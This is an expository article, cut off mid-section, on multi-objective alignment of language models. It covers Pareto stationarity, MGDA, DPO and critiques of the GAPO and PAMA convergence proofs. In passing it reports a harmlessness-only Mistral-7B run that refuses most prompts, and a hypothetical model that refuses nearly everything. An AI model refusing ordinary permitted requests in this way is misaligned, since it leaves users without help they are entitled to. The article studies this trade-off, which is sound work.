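# What guarantees of Pareto stationary points say about multi-objective alignment

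## Training a model on several objectives, and the terms used to judge the result

Multi-objective alignment means training a language model to meet several standards of good behaviour at once, when improving on one can make the model worse on another. The usual pair is helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict because a model that answers every request will sometimes help someone do damage, but avoiding every risk would mean turning away people with ordinary questions. To handle such conflicts, researchers have borrowed from multi-objective optimisation, a field that grew out of operations research and takes much of its vocabulary from the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

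Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. They fine-tuned models of about four billion parameters, from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, on pairs of answers. Each pair has one label for which answer is more helpful and another for which is more harmless. Users of their method, RACO, set a weight for each label before training, for instance 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. They also prove that, under smoothness assumptions, any point at which the training settles is Pareto stationary, which means roughly that no small change to the model would improve both objectives at once.

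Suppose a developer wants a model to strike a particular balance, such as talking frankly about drug doses but refusing to help with a poisoning. From the proof, the developer might be able to conclude that the trained model has this balance, that it comes close, or only that training stopped when no easy improvements were left. Deciding which conclusion is justified requires exact terms and some understanding of what the training does.

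### From preference data to a trained model

The standard procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, has three phases. Developers take a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on good example answers. The fine-tuned model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. From these marks the developers fit a reward model, a network that gives every answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The fit usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores:

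$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

In the last phase the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The quantity to maximise is

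$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, with parameters θ, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The number β sets the price of moving away from π<sub>ref</sub>, the reference model. Without this penalty the model could drift to text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse into a few high-scoring answers.

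The model from the first phase normally serves as both the reference model and the starting point for training. The starting model only sets the initial parameters, while the reference model remains part of the objective throughout the run.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The penalised problem above has an exact solution, in which the best model's probability for an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(*r*/β). Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula around, so that the reward becomes β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between two rewards counts, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from a preferred answer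 *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)\right]$$

Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The reference model in the formula's denominators takes the place of an explicit penalty, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out.

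All of this assumes one kind of preference. The helpful-and-harmless version goes back to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), for which Anthropic collected separate data on the two qualities. Some crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and picked the better of two answers; others tried to provoke it and picked the more harmful one. Reward models fitted mainly to one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. Bai and colleagues then fitted a single reward model to a mixture of both, so the mixture sets the balance between the two qualities before the language model's training begins.

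Later methods mostly keep the objectives separate for longer. An objective here is any quantity that training is meant to improve, whether a reward to raise or a loss to lower. With reinforcement learning, there is one reward model per objective. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, writes each objective as its own expected reward minus its own KL penalty. With DPO, there is one loss per objective, and the answer preferred under one objective can be the one rejected under another. When Chen and colleagues trained RACO on summaries of Reddit posts, one objective favoured the summary that annotators judged better and the other favoured the shorter one. In 60% of about 93,000 examples, the summary judged better was also the longer one.

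*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports two control runs that show how strongly objectives can conflict. Both started from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B that scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness on the paper's reward models. Training on helpfulness alone raised the helpfulness score to 9.52 and lowered the harmlessness score to −11.77. Training on harmlessness alone raised harmlessness to 13.05 but lowered helpfulness to −7.21, and the resulting model refused most prompts.

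### Comparing finished models

Pairs of numbers like these are trade-offs, the combinations of levels, one for each objective, that trained models reach. One model dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Often neither of two models dominates the other. A model is Pareto optimal when no other attainable model dominates it. It is weakly Pareto optimal when no other attainable model is better on *every* objective, which is an easier condition to satisfy. The Pareto front is the set of trade-offs that the Pareto optimal models reach.

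Take five invented models, scored from 0 to 10, and suppose that no others are attainable.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Dominated by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | none | Pareto optimal |
| B | 6 | 5 | none | Pareto optimal |
| C | 3 | 9 | none | Pareto optimal |
| D | 5 | 4 | B | neither |
| E | 1 | 9 | C | weakly Pareto optimal only |

The front consists of (9, 2), (6, 5) and (3, 9). There is no reason to choose D, since B is better on both objectives. E is a model that refuses nearly everything. C dominates E because it is just as harmless and more helpful. But E is still weakly Pareto optimal, because no model scores above 9 for harmlessness and so none beats E on both objectives. Full Pareto optimality excludes only dominated models, so A and C both qualify even though they are very different products.

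### Gradients and Pareto stationarity

A real model has billions of parameters, so nobody can list the attainable alternatives and compare them. Training uses local information instead. The gradient of objective *i*, written ∇J<sub>i</sub>(θ), is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the objective changes as that parameter changes. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase. For a small step in direction *d*, the product ∇J<sub>i</sub>(θ)·*d* gives the rate at which the objective rises or falls "to first order", which means ignoring curvature.

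A point θ is Pareto stationary when no direction *d* makes ∇J<sub>i</sub>(θ)·*d* positive for every objective. For losses, "positive" becomes "negative". Some authors, including Chen and colleagues, use the term "Pareto critical" instead. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026), which has a convergence theorem for models that call external tools, likewise explains its condition as meaning that no direction improves all objectives to first order.

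There is an equivalent form, which *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) takes as the definition. A point is Pareto stationary when there are non-negative numbers λ<sub>1</sub>, …, λ<sub>m</sub>, summing to one, such that

$$\lambda_1 \nabla J_1(\theta) + \dots + \lambda_m \nabla J_m(\theta) = 0$$

These numbers are the multipliers. They average the gradients in such a way that everything cancels.

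The two forms are equivalent. If some weighted average of the gradients is zero, then for any direction *d* the same weighted average of the rates ∇J<sub>i</sub>·*d* is also zero. An average of positive numbers cannot be zero, so no direction raises every objective. Conversely, if no weighted average of the gradients is zero, let *v* be the shortest vector among all such averages. By a standard result in geometry, *v* makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with every gradient, so a small step along *v* improves all objectives and the point is not stationary. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, repeats this step until *v* is zero.

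With two objectives, a point is Pareto stationary if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions or if one of them is zero. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and its helpfulness gradient is (2, 0) and its harmlessness gradient is (−1, 0). Raising the first parameter increases helpfulness and reduces harmlessness, while changing the second affects neither to first order. Multipliers of 1/3 for helpfulness and 2/3 for harmlessness make the gradients cancel.

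Suppose someone trains a model for harmlessness alone until the gradient of that objective is zero. The model is then Pareto stationary, with multiplier 1 on harmlessness and 0 on helpfulness, however unhelpful it has become. The refusing model of Li and colleagues would also have met the definition if it had reached such a point. Pareto stationarity alone therefore does not rule out very lopsided trade-offs.

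Researchers prove convergence to Pareto stationary points mostly because gradient methods can guarantee it. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, call Pareto stationarity "the standard measure of performance" in the field, and use the length of the shortest average gradient to gauge how far a run is from reaching it. Every Pareto optimal point of a smooth problem without constraints is stationary, but a stationary point may not be Pareto optimal. Descriptions of the theorems sometimes blur this difference. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, prove convergence to a Pareto stationary point, but their abstract describes it as one "where no objective can be improved without degrading at least one other", which describes a Pareto optimal point.

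### Weights and multipliers

The oldest way to train on several objectives is to turn them into one. Someone picks objective weights *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>m</sub>, non-negative and summing to one, and training then maximises the weighted sum

$$w_1 J_1(\theta) + \dots + w_m J_m(\theta)$$

also known as linear scalarisation. In reinforcement learning the weights usually multiply the rewards, with one KL penalty for the total, and in DPO they multiply the losses. A developer who wants a range of models repeats the run with different weights.

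Objective weights and multipliers look the same on paper, since both are lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. A person chooses the weights before training. The multipliers are a fact about the point at which training ended up. For two objectives the multiplier that MGDA puts on the first has a closed form, which Fernnado, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, write out. With *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> for the gradients, it is

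$$\lambda_1 = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Only gradients appear on the right-hand side, and there is no slot in which anyone could enter a wish.

The multipliers do not measure how much importance the model or its developers attach to each objective, because they change with the scale of the rewards. In the two-parameter example, the formula gives helpfulness a multiplier of 1/3. If the developer doubles the scale of the helpfulness reward, its gradient becomes (4, 0). The multiplier for helpfulness then falls to 1/5 and the other rises to 4/5, even though the model and its answers have not changed.

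The two lists can coincide at any point where the gradient of the weighted sum is zero, because the chosen weights then cancel the gradients and can serve as multipliers. RACO's theorem covers this case because the points where training settles are stationary for the weighted loss as well as Pareto stationary. Chen and colleagues write *w* for the user's weights and λ for the multipliers, which makes the claim easy to follow. He and Maghsudi use the letter *c* and the word "weight" for both the coefficients of the weighted sum and the numbers that make the gradients cancel, so a reader could easily mistake their theorem for one about the balance someone asked for.

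### What "the trade-off people prefer" could mean

A, B and C in the table are all Pareto optimal, so a proof that training reaches the Pareto front would not be enough to choose among them. A proof of stationarity guarantees even less. Judging whether training reached the right trade-off requires a standard from outside the mathematics. Researchers use at least three such standards and don't always specify which one they mean.

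The most common way to express a preferred trade-off is to state a list of weights. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes its weight vector as "encoding the user's trade-off". In their survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a customer-service application that puts more weight on safety and an educational tool that puts more on reasoning and factual accuracy. With equal weights, the model to pick from the table is C, whose average of 6 beats the 5.5 of both A and B. It is hard to know what a stated weight of 0.8 was meant to achieve. Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that there is no widely used way to test whether a model's responses reflect the weights a user gave.

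A preference can also be a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible outcome and so ranks whole trade-offs. A weighted sum is the special case in which an extra point of helpfulness is worth the same however harmful the model already is. Many people would not value helpfulness that way. They might want the most helpful model with harmlessness of at least 5, which is B. No weighted sum would rank B first, because A ranks first when the weight on helpfulness is above about 0.54 and C ranks first when it is below. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that helpfulness and harmlessness have "no natural scalarization", and its method maximises one objective subject to lower bounds on the others. *Efficient First-Order Optimization on the Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Learning* (2025) takes a more general approach, using a further preference criterion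 to select among the weakly Pareto optimal points. Someone still has to specify the utility function, but it can describe what they want more fully than a list of weights can.

The remaining possibility is to let people choose between finished models. Bai and colleagues showed crowdworkers answers from different models and converted their choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Some methods in the survey by Chen and colleagues aim to offer a similar choice by producing several Pareto optimal models for the user to select from. An advantage of this approach is that people don't have to quantify the balance they want, since they may recognise a good one without being able to describe it. However, they can only choose among the models offered, and one group of crowdworkers may not want what another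 group of users wants.

As the table shows, these standards can lead to different judgments of the same five models, so a method might meet one standard and miss another. The later sections test the guarantee of Pareto stationarity against each standard: stated weights, a utility function over outcomes, and the choices people make when presented with the models.

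## What the convergence theorems prove

Most proofs that training reaches a Pareto stationary point build on one calculation, which MGDA repeats at every step. Doing this short calculation by hand makes it easier to see what the theorems guarantee and what they don't.

### One step of MGDA

At the current parameters, MGDA takes the gradients *g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g*<sub>m</sub> of the objectives and finds the shortest vector among their weighted averages. This is the minimum-norm problem:

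$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_m} \|c_1 g_1 + \dots + c_m g_m\|^2 \quad \text{with } c_i \ge 0 \text{ and } c_1 + \dots + c_m = 1$$

If the shortest vector, *v*, is not zero, MGDA moves the parameters by η*v*, where η is the step size, and starts again. If *v* is zero, the point is Pareto stationary and the coefficients *c*<sub>i</sub> are its multipliers.

With two gradients there is only one number to find. If the first gradient gets *c* and the second gets 1 − *c*, the squared length of the average is

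$$\|g_2\|^2 + 2c\, g_2\cdot(g_1 - g_2) + c^2 \|g_1 - g_2\|^2$$

This is a parabola in *c*. Setting its slope to zero gives the closed form from the previous section, cut off at 0 and 1.

Suppose the helpfulness gradient is (2, 0) and the harmlessness gradient is (−1, 1). The parabola is 2 − 8*c* + 10*c*², which is lowest at *c* = 0.4. The coefficients are therefore 0.4 and 0.6, and the shortest vector is

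$$v = 0.4\,(2, 0) + 0.6\,(-1, 1) = (0.2,\ 0.6)$$

The inner product of *v* with each gradient is 0.4, so a small step along *v* improves both objectives. Fixed weights don't guarantee this. With equal weights, the vector is (0.5, 0.5), which improves helpfulness at rate 1 and leaves harmlessness unchanged. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the vector is (1.4, 0.2), and harmlessness worsens at rate 1.2.

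The shortest vector works for any set of gradients. Suppose some gradient *g*<sub>i</sub> had an inner product with *v* smaller than ‖*v*‖². Shift a small share ε of the average towards that gradient. The new squared length is

$$\|v\|^2 + 2\varepsilon\,(g_i \cdot v - \|v\|^2) + \varepsilon^2 \|g_i - v\|^2$$

The middle term is negative and, for small ε, outweighs the last one, so the new average would be shorter than *v*, which is impossible. Therefore *g*<sub>i</sub>·*v* ≥ ‖*v*‖² for every objective, and all of these products are positive whenever *v* is not zero. Chen (2026) starts from this inequality in *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*. The two sides are equal for every objective whose coefficient is positive, which is why both rates in the example were 0.4.

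The cut-off applies when one gradient is short and the other points in broadly the same direction. If the harmlessness gradient were (0.5, 0.5), the formula would give *c* = −0.2, which the cut-off raises to 0. MGDA would then follow the harmlessness gradient alone, and helpfulness would still improve at rate 1, compared with 0.5 for harmlessness.

### From one step to a whole run

Convergence theorems usually treat the objectives as losses *f*<sub>i</sub> to reduce, so each step subtracts η*v* from the parameters. The standard assumptions are that every loss has a lower bound and is smooth. Smoothness means that, for some constant *L*, moving the parameters any distance changes the gradient by at most *L* times that distance. The step size η must also be small enough, for example at most 1/*L*, that curvature can't cancel the decrease in loss expected from the gradient.

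Under these assumptions, a step from θ<sub>t</sub> to θ<sub>t+1</sub> changes each loss as follows:

$$f_i(\theta_{t+1}) \le f_i(\theta_t) - \eta\, g_i \cdot v_t + \frac{L}{2}\eta^2\|v_t\|^2 \le f_i(\theta_t) - \frac{\eta}{2}\|v_t\|^2$$

Every loss falls by at least η/2 times the squared length of *v*<sub>t</sub>. No loss can fall below its lower bound, so the squared lengths over a whole run have a finite sum. After *T* steps the smallest of them satisfies

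$$\min_{t<T} \|v_t\|^2 \le \frac{2\,\big(f_i(\theta_0) - f_i^{\inf}\big)}{\eta\, T}$$

where *f*<sub>i</sub><sup>inf</sup> is the lower bound. The length itself therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T*, and a bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps.

Hu and colleagues prove the same 1/√*T* rate for a large family of methods, and note that in general no better rate is possible even with a single objective. They show that a method converges to Pareto stationarity if its update is a weighted average of the gradients and does not make any objective worse to first order. A run that switches at random between several such methods also converges.

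Gradient descent on a plain weighted sum can make an objective worse along the way, but Hu and colleagues point out that it converges at the same rate as MGDA. At the end of the run, the weights serve as the multipliers that Pareto stationarity requires, even if they are 0.99 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. The guarantee is therefore no reason to expect a better trade-off from MGDA than from a weighted sum.

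Methods with the same guarantee can also give different results. Hu and colleagues trained small networks to predict people's income, with one loss for accuracy and two for fairness between groups. MGDA reached 75.7% accuracy, with fairness gaps of 61.0% and 7.6%. DualProj takes the average gradient and projects it onto the directions that harm no objective. It did better on all three measures, with 79.0% accuracy and gaps of 54.0% and 6.2%. These figures are averages over four runs that may not have fully converged, which may explain part of the difference.

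A stronger theorem holds when every loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and falls at every step. For some set of weights, the weighted sum of the losses then approaches its minimum at rate 1/*T*. The theorem guarantees only that these weights exist, and nobody chooses them. The losses of a neural network are also not convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not cover them.

### What sampling noise changes

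In practice, developers estimate each gradient from a batch of examples. Even if these estimates are right on average, the MGDA vector computed from them can be wrong on average, because its coefficients depend on the same noisy gradients.

At a Pareto stationary point, the true gradients might be (1, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 0) for harmlessness. If the first estimate is exact and the second is (−1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability, MGDA gives helpfulness a coefficient of 0.6 each time, and its vector is (0.2, 0.4) or (0.2, −0.4). The average is (0.2, 0) rather than zero. The noise makes the estimated harmlessness gradient longer than the true one, so MGDA gives it less weight and drifts, on average, towards helpfulness from a point where it should stop.

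Chen proves rates for several ways of controlling this error. The simplest is to increase the batch size in proportion to the step number. The MoCo method of Fernando and colleagues instead keeps the batch size constant and maintains a running average of each objective's gradient. A variant, MoCo+, also corrects that average by evaluating each new batch at both the old and the new parameters. The table gives the rates for the squared length of the shortest average gradient, with the noise-free rate for comparison.

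| Setting | Squared length after *T* steps | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | 1/*T* | Hu and colleagues |
| Noisy gradients, growing batches | 1/*T*, up to logarithms | Chen |
| Noisy gradients, constant batches, MoCo | 1/√*T* | Chen |
| Noisy gradients, constant batches, MoCo+ | 1/*T*<sup>2/3</sup>, up to logarithms | Chen |

Growing batches look as good as exact gradients only because the table gives rates per step. If the batch at step *t* has about *t* examples, then *T* steps use about *T*²/2 examples, so the rate per example is no better than MoCo's.

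For growing batches, the best earlier bound was 1/*T*<sup>1/4</sup>. The earlier proof compared the noisy vector with the true one, but the direction of the shortest average can change abruptly when the gradients change a little. Its length never changes by more than the gradients do, and Chen got the faster rate by tracking the length alone. The approach came from ChatGPT's response to a request for homework solutions, and Chen then checked and reorganised the proof.

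The guarantee with noise holds on average over the whole run, so the algorithm in the theorem returns a model drawn at random from those produced along the way. Developers would normally keep the final model, which Chen notes has no guarantee of its own. The bound also uses gradients on the training examples, and a model that is stationary on these may not be stationary on the prompts that users write.

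### What the bound measures

All of these theorems bound the length of the shortest average gradient, but not the distance between the trade-off reached and one that anybody wants.

A model with a single parameter θ illustrates the difference. Let one objective be −θ², which is highest at θ = 0, and the other −(θ − 1)², which is highest at θ = 1. Between 0 and 1 the gradients have opposite signs, so some weighted average of them is zero. Every point in this range is therefore Pareto stationary and scores zero on the measure, the best possible score. If a developer wants θ = 0.8, a run that ends at 0.1 satisfies the theorem as well as one that ends at 0.8. A run that ends at 1.01 gets a worse score, 0.02, even though it is much closer to 0.8 than the run that ends at 0.1.

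The length also depends on the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward halves every gradient, and therefore the length of their shortest average, even though the model's answers are the same. A threshold such as "below 0.01" therefore has no fixed meaning for behaviour.

The noise-free bound depends on the starting model only through the gap between one loss's initial value and its lower bound. This gap affects how fast the method converges, not where it converges. The other inputs to Chen's bound for noisy gradients are the step sizes, the noise level, the batch sizes and the number of objectives. Neither bound includes a user's objective weights. RACO's theorem does, so it needs separate treatment.

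The parameters may not converge. With exact gradients, the length of *v*<sub>t</sub> tends to zero, but a loss such as *e*<sup>−θ</sup> has a gradient that approaches zero as θ grows without bound. Hu and colleagues state that if the parameters do converge, the limit point must be Pareto stationary.

### GAPO: a direction at one point

Li and colleagues tested Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO) on Mistral-7B. They were concerned that MGDA gives too much weight to objectives with short gradients, even though those objectives may already be close to their best values. GAPO therefore divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, and solves the minimum-norm problem for the rescaled gradients.

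By their Theorem 3.2, if the current point is not Pareto stationary, the resulting vector is nonzero and has a positive inner product with every objective's gradient. The proof uses a direction that improves all objectives, which must exist at such a point, to show that the vector is nonzero. It then derives the same inequality as for MGDA. In the example with (2, 0) and (−1, 1), dividing each gradient by its length gives coefficients of one half each and the vector (0.15, 0.35), rounded. Helpfulness improves at rate 0.29 and harmlessness at rate 0.21.

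The theorem covers one direction at one point. It involves no sequence of steps, step size or smoothness assumption, so it can't establish convergence by itself. Yet according to the abstract, the theoretical analysis demonstrates that GAPO "converges towards a Pareto optimal solution". That would also require proof that following good directions makes a run converge, and that the stationary point it reaches is optimal.

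One could probably prove that GAPO converges to a Pareto stationary point when the gradients are exact. The descent argument above does not apply directly to GAPO's vector, because it then guarantees a gain only while the step size is below 2‖*g*<sub>i</sub>‖<sup>p</sup>/*L* for every objective, where *p* is 1 or 2 depending on the rescaling. A fixed step size violates this condition once any gradient becomes short enough. But if GAPO's vector is scaled to be a weighted average of the original gradients, it meets both of Hu and colleagues' conditions, and their 1/√*T* rate follows. However, a Pareto stationary point may not be Pareto optimal, as Li and colleagues state in the body of their paper.

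The training code also departs from the theorem. Storing a full gradient for each objective takes too much memory in a large model, so Li and colleagues use the last layer's gradients instead. Coefficients that suit the last layer may not suit the rest of the network. Suppose a model has one parameter in its last layer and one elsewhere, and two objectives have gradients (1, 3) and (−1, −1). The last-layer entries are 1 and −1, which give coefficients of one half each. The combined update is (0, 1), which makes the second objective worse at rate 1. The full gradients give (−0.4, 0.2), which improves both objectives, but the last-layer gradients alone are not enough to find this direction.

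The update rule printed in the paper's appendix applies the coefficients to the original losses instead of the rescaled gradients, though this may only be a notation error. If the code followed the printed rule, GAPO with two objectives and gradients divided by their lengths would minimize an equally weighted sum of the losses, because two vectors of equal length always get coefficients of one half.

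### PAMA: a minimum taken over advantages

Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment (PAMA), by He and Maghsudi, avoids the memory problem differently. It is a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO gives each generated token an advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected after that token was chosen. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. PAMA computes one advantage per objective and sets every negative advantage to zero.

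For a single token, the gradient of every objective is a multiple of the same vector, the gradient of that token's probability. The multiples are proportional to the advantages. He and Maghsudi use this to bound the length of the combined gradient by a product of two factors, of which only one depends on the coefficients:

$$\Big|\sum_i c_i A_i\Big| \cdot \Big\|\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\nabla_\theta \pi\Big\|$$

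Here *A*<sub>i</sub> is the advantage for objective *i*, which PAMA also sets to zero once the token's probability exceeds the reference model's by a fixed margin. Minimising the first factor involves one number per objective instead of billions. For ten objectives and ten billion parameters, the paper estimates that finding the coefficients takes ten operations, compared with about 10<sup>12</sup> for MGDA.

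The solution is simple because an average of non-negative numbers is smallest when all the weight goes to the smallest of them. Advantages of 3 and 0.5 therefore combine to 0.5. PAMA replaces negative advantages with 0 before combining them, so 3 and −2 become 3 and 0, which combine to 0. As a result, PAMA reinforces a token only when its advantage is positive for every objective, and it never directly lowers the probability of a token whose advantages are all negative.

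According to Theorem 2 of the paper, this procedure converges to a Pareto stationary point. A point is Pareto stationary only if a single set of multipliers cancels the gradients of the whole objectives, which are averages over many tokens and prompts. It therefore matters whether PAMA chooses its coefficients once per batch or separately for every token. The paper does not state which outright, but its pseudocode solves the minimum problem on advantages, which the paper defines for each time step, so the natural reading is one set of coefficients per token.

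The proof treats the model's policy as a single number, so it does not settle the question. A language model has a probability for every token in every context, and changing the parameters raises some of these probabilities and lowers others. He and Maghsudi omit the average over tokens for simplicity. This omission affects the derivation, although they write that it does not.

Suppose a model answers a prompt with one of three single-token responses, each with probability 1/3. Response X earns a reward of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, Y earns 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and Z earns 0 for both. On each objective, the expected reward is 1/3, so the response that earns 1 has an advantage of 2/3 and the other two have an advantage of −1/3.

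| Response | Rewards | Advantages after clipping | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 0 | 2/3, 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0, 1 | 0, 2/3 | 0 |
| Z | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every combined advantage is zero, so the update vanishes and training stops. Yet moving Z's probability to X and Y in equal parts would raise both expected rewards from 1/3 to 1/2. This point is not Pareto stationary either. If the model has one parameter per response, a score that the softmax function turns into a probability, the gradients of the two objectives are proportional to (2, −1, −1) and (−1, 2, −1). Any weighted average of these has −1 in the last place, so no single set of multipliers can cancel them. A KL penalty would not help if this were the starting model, because the penalty's gradient is zero when the trained model equals the reference model.

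If PAMA chose one set of coefficients per batch, a vanishing update would supply the multipliers that the definition of Pareto stationarity requires. But taking the minimum of the averaged advantages would put all the weight on one objective, regardless of which way the gradients point. Following one objective's gradient can make another worse, so the argument that every loss keeps falling would fail.

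The proof also has smaller problems. One step uses a sum in which each gradient is multiplied by the gap between an objective's advantage and the smallest advantage to infer that the combined gradients shrink. This gap is zero for the objective with the smallest advantage, so the sum gives no information about the gradients. A slightly smaller step size would repair this in the one-number setting. The smoothness assumption is harder to repair because PPO's gradient jumps to zero when a token's probability passes the clipping limit. The LLaMA-2 runs also used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step separately and so does not follow the update in the theorem.

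He and Maghsudi acknowledge that the best guarantee for existing gradient-based methods is convergence to Pareto stationary points, but they describe the result of Theorem 2 as convergence to a "balanced trade-off". A model trained on harmlessness alone until it stops changing would also meet their definition of Pareto stationarity. PAMA's rule has a kind of balance at each step, because either objective can block a change, but this doesn't make the end point balanced. With the three responses above, the update vanishes whatever probabilities the model starts with, as long as none of them is zero. A model that begins with 90% on X and 5% each on Y and Z stays there, with an expected reward of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.05 for harmlessness. Real training usually offers some responses that are better than average on both objectives, so PAMA can make progress, but its theorem doesn't prove that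 the point where it stops is balanced or even Pareto stationary.

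## When a Pareto stationary point is Pareto optimal and when it is not

A convergence theorem establishes convergence to a Pareto stationary point, but a developer choosing between finished models wants a Pareto optimal one, meaning one that no other attainable model dominates. Whether a stationary point is Pareto optimal depends mainly on whether the losses are convex.

### What convexity adds

*Convergence rates analysis of a multiobjective proximal gradient method* (Tanabe, Fukuda and Yamashita, 2020) collects the classical results in one lemma. Each part has a short proof when the losses are smooth and the parameters are unconstrained.

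Every weakly Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, whatever the shape of the losses. If a point is not stationary, some direction lowers every loss to first order, so a short enough step in that direction gives a model that is better on every objective. The original point is therefore not weakly Pareto optimal.

The converse holds if every loss is convex, but not in general. At a stationary point, the multipliers λ<sub>i</sub> make the gradient of the sum λ<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + … + λ<sub>m</sub>*f*<sub>m</sub> zero. Because the losses are convex, so is this sum, and a convex function with zero gradient is at its global minimum. No model can have a lower value on every loss, because that would make the sum lower too, so the stationary point is weakly Pareto optimal.

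A weakly Pareto optimal stationary point may still be dominated, because an objective with a multiplier of zero has no effect on the weighted sum and could have room to improve. Strict convexity of every loss rules this out. A strictly convex loss is lower at the midpoint between two points than the average of its values at those points. Suppose some other point *y* were at least as good as the stationary point *x* on every loss. The midpoint would then be better than *x* on every loss, so *x* would not be weakly Pareto optimal. Therefore no such *y* exists, and *x* is Pareto optimal.

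Convexity can also give the length of the shortest average gradient, *v*, a practical meaning. Tanabe and colleagues measure how far a point is from weak optimality by the largest amount by which some other point beats it on every loss at once. If every loss curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, their results imply

$$\sup_y \min_i \{f_i(x) - f_i(y)\} \le \frac{\|v\|^2}{2\mu}$$

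With μ = 1 and a length of 0.1, no other model can be better by more than 0.005 on every loss. Tanabe and colleagues also define a weaker condition that gives a similar bound, but every case in which they prove it holds is convex.

Without convexity, a loss can have several valleys. Take a model with one parameter θ and the losses

$$f_1(\theta) = 3\theta^4 - 16\theta^3 + 18\theta^2 + 27, \qquad f_2(\theta) = f_1(\theta - 0.5)$$

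The loss *f*<sub>1</sub> has a shallow valley at θ = 0, a hump at θ = 1 and a deep valley at θ = 3. The loss *f*<sub>2</sub> has the same curve, shifted half a unit to the right. In three ranges of θ, the two slopes have opposite signs or one of them is zero, so every point there is Pareto stationary.

| θ | *f*<sub>1</sub> | *f*<sub>2</sub> | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 27 to 29.7 | 33.7 to 27 | stationary but dominated |
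| 1 to 1.5 | 32 to 28.7 | 29.7 to 32 | stationary but dominated |
| 3 to 3.5 | 0 to 11.7 | 6.7 to 0 | Pareto optimal |

At θ = 0.2 the losses are about 27.6 and 29.1, and MGDA stops because any small change raises one of them. Both losses are much lower at θ = 3.2, about 1.6 and 2.7, but to get there training would have to cross the hump, where both are higher than at θ = 0.2.

### When one objective is already satisfied

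A point is Pareto stationary if the gradient of even one objective is zero there, as in the earlier example of a model trained on harmlessness alone. The two objectives conflicted in that example, but the same failure can occur when a single model is best on every objective.

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, give a problem with two parameters in which this happens:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \theta_1^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = 20\left[\exp\big((\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2 - 1)^2\big) - 1\right]$$

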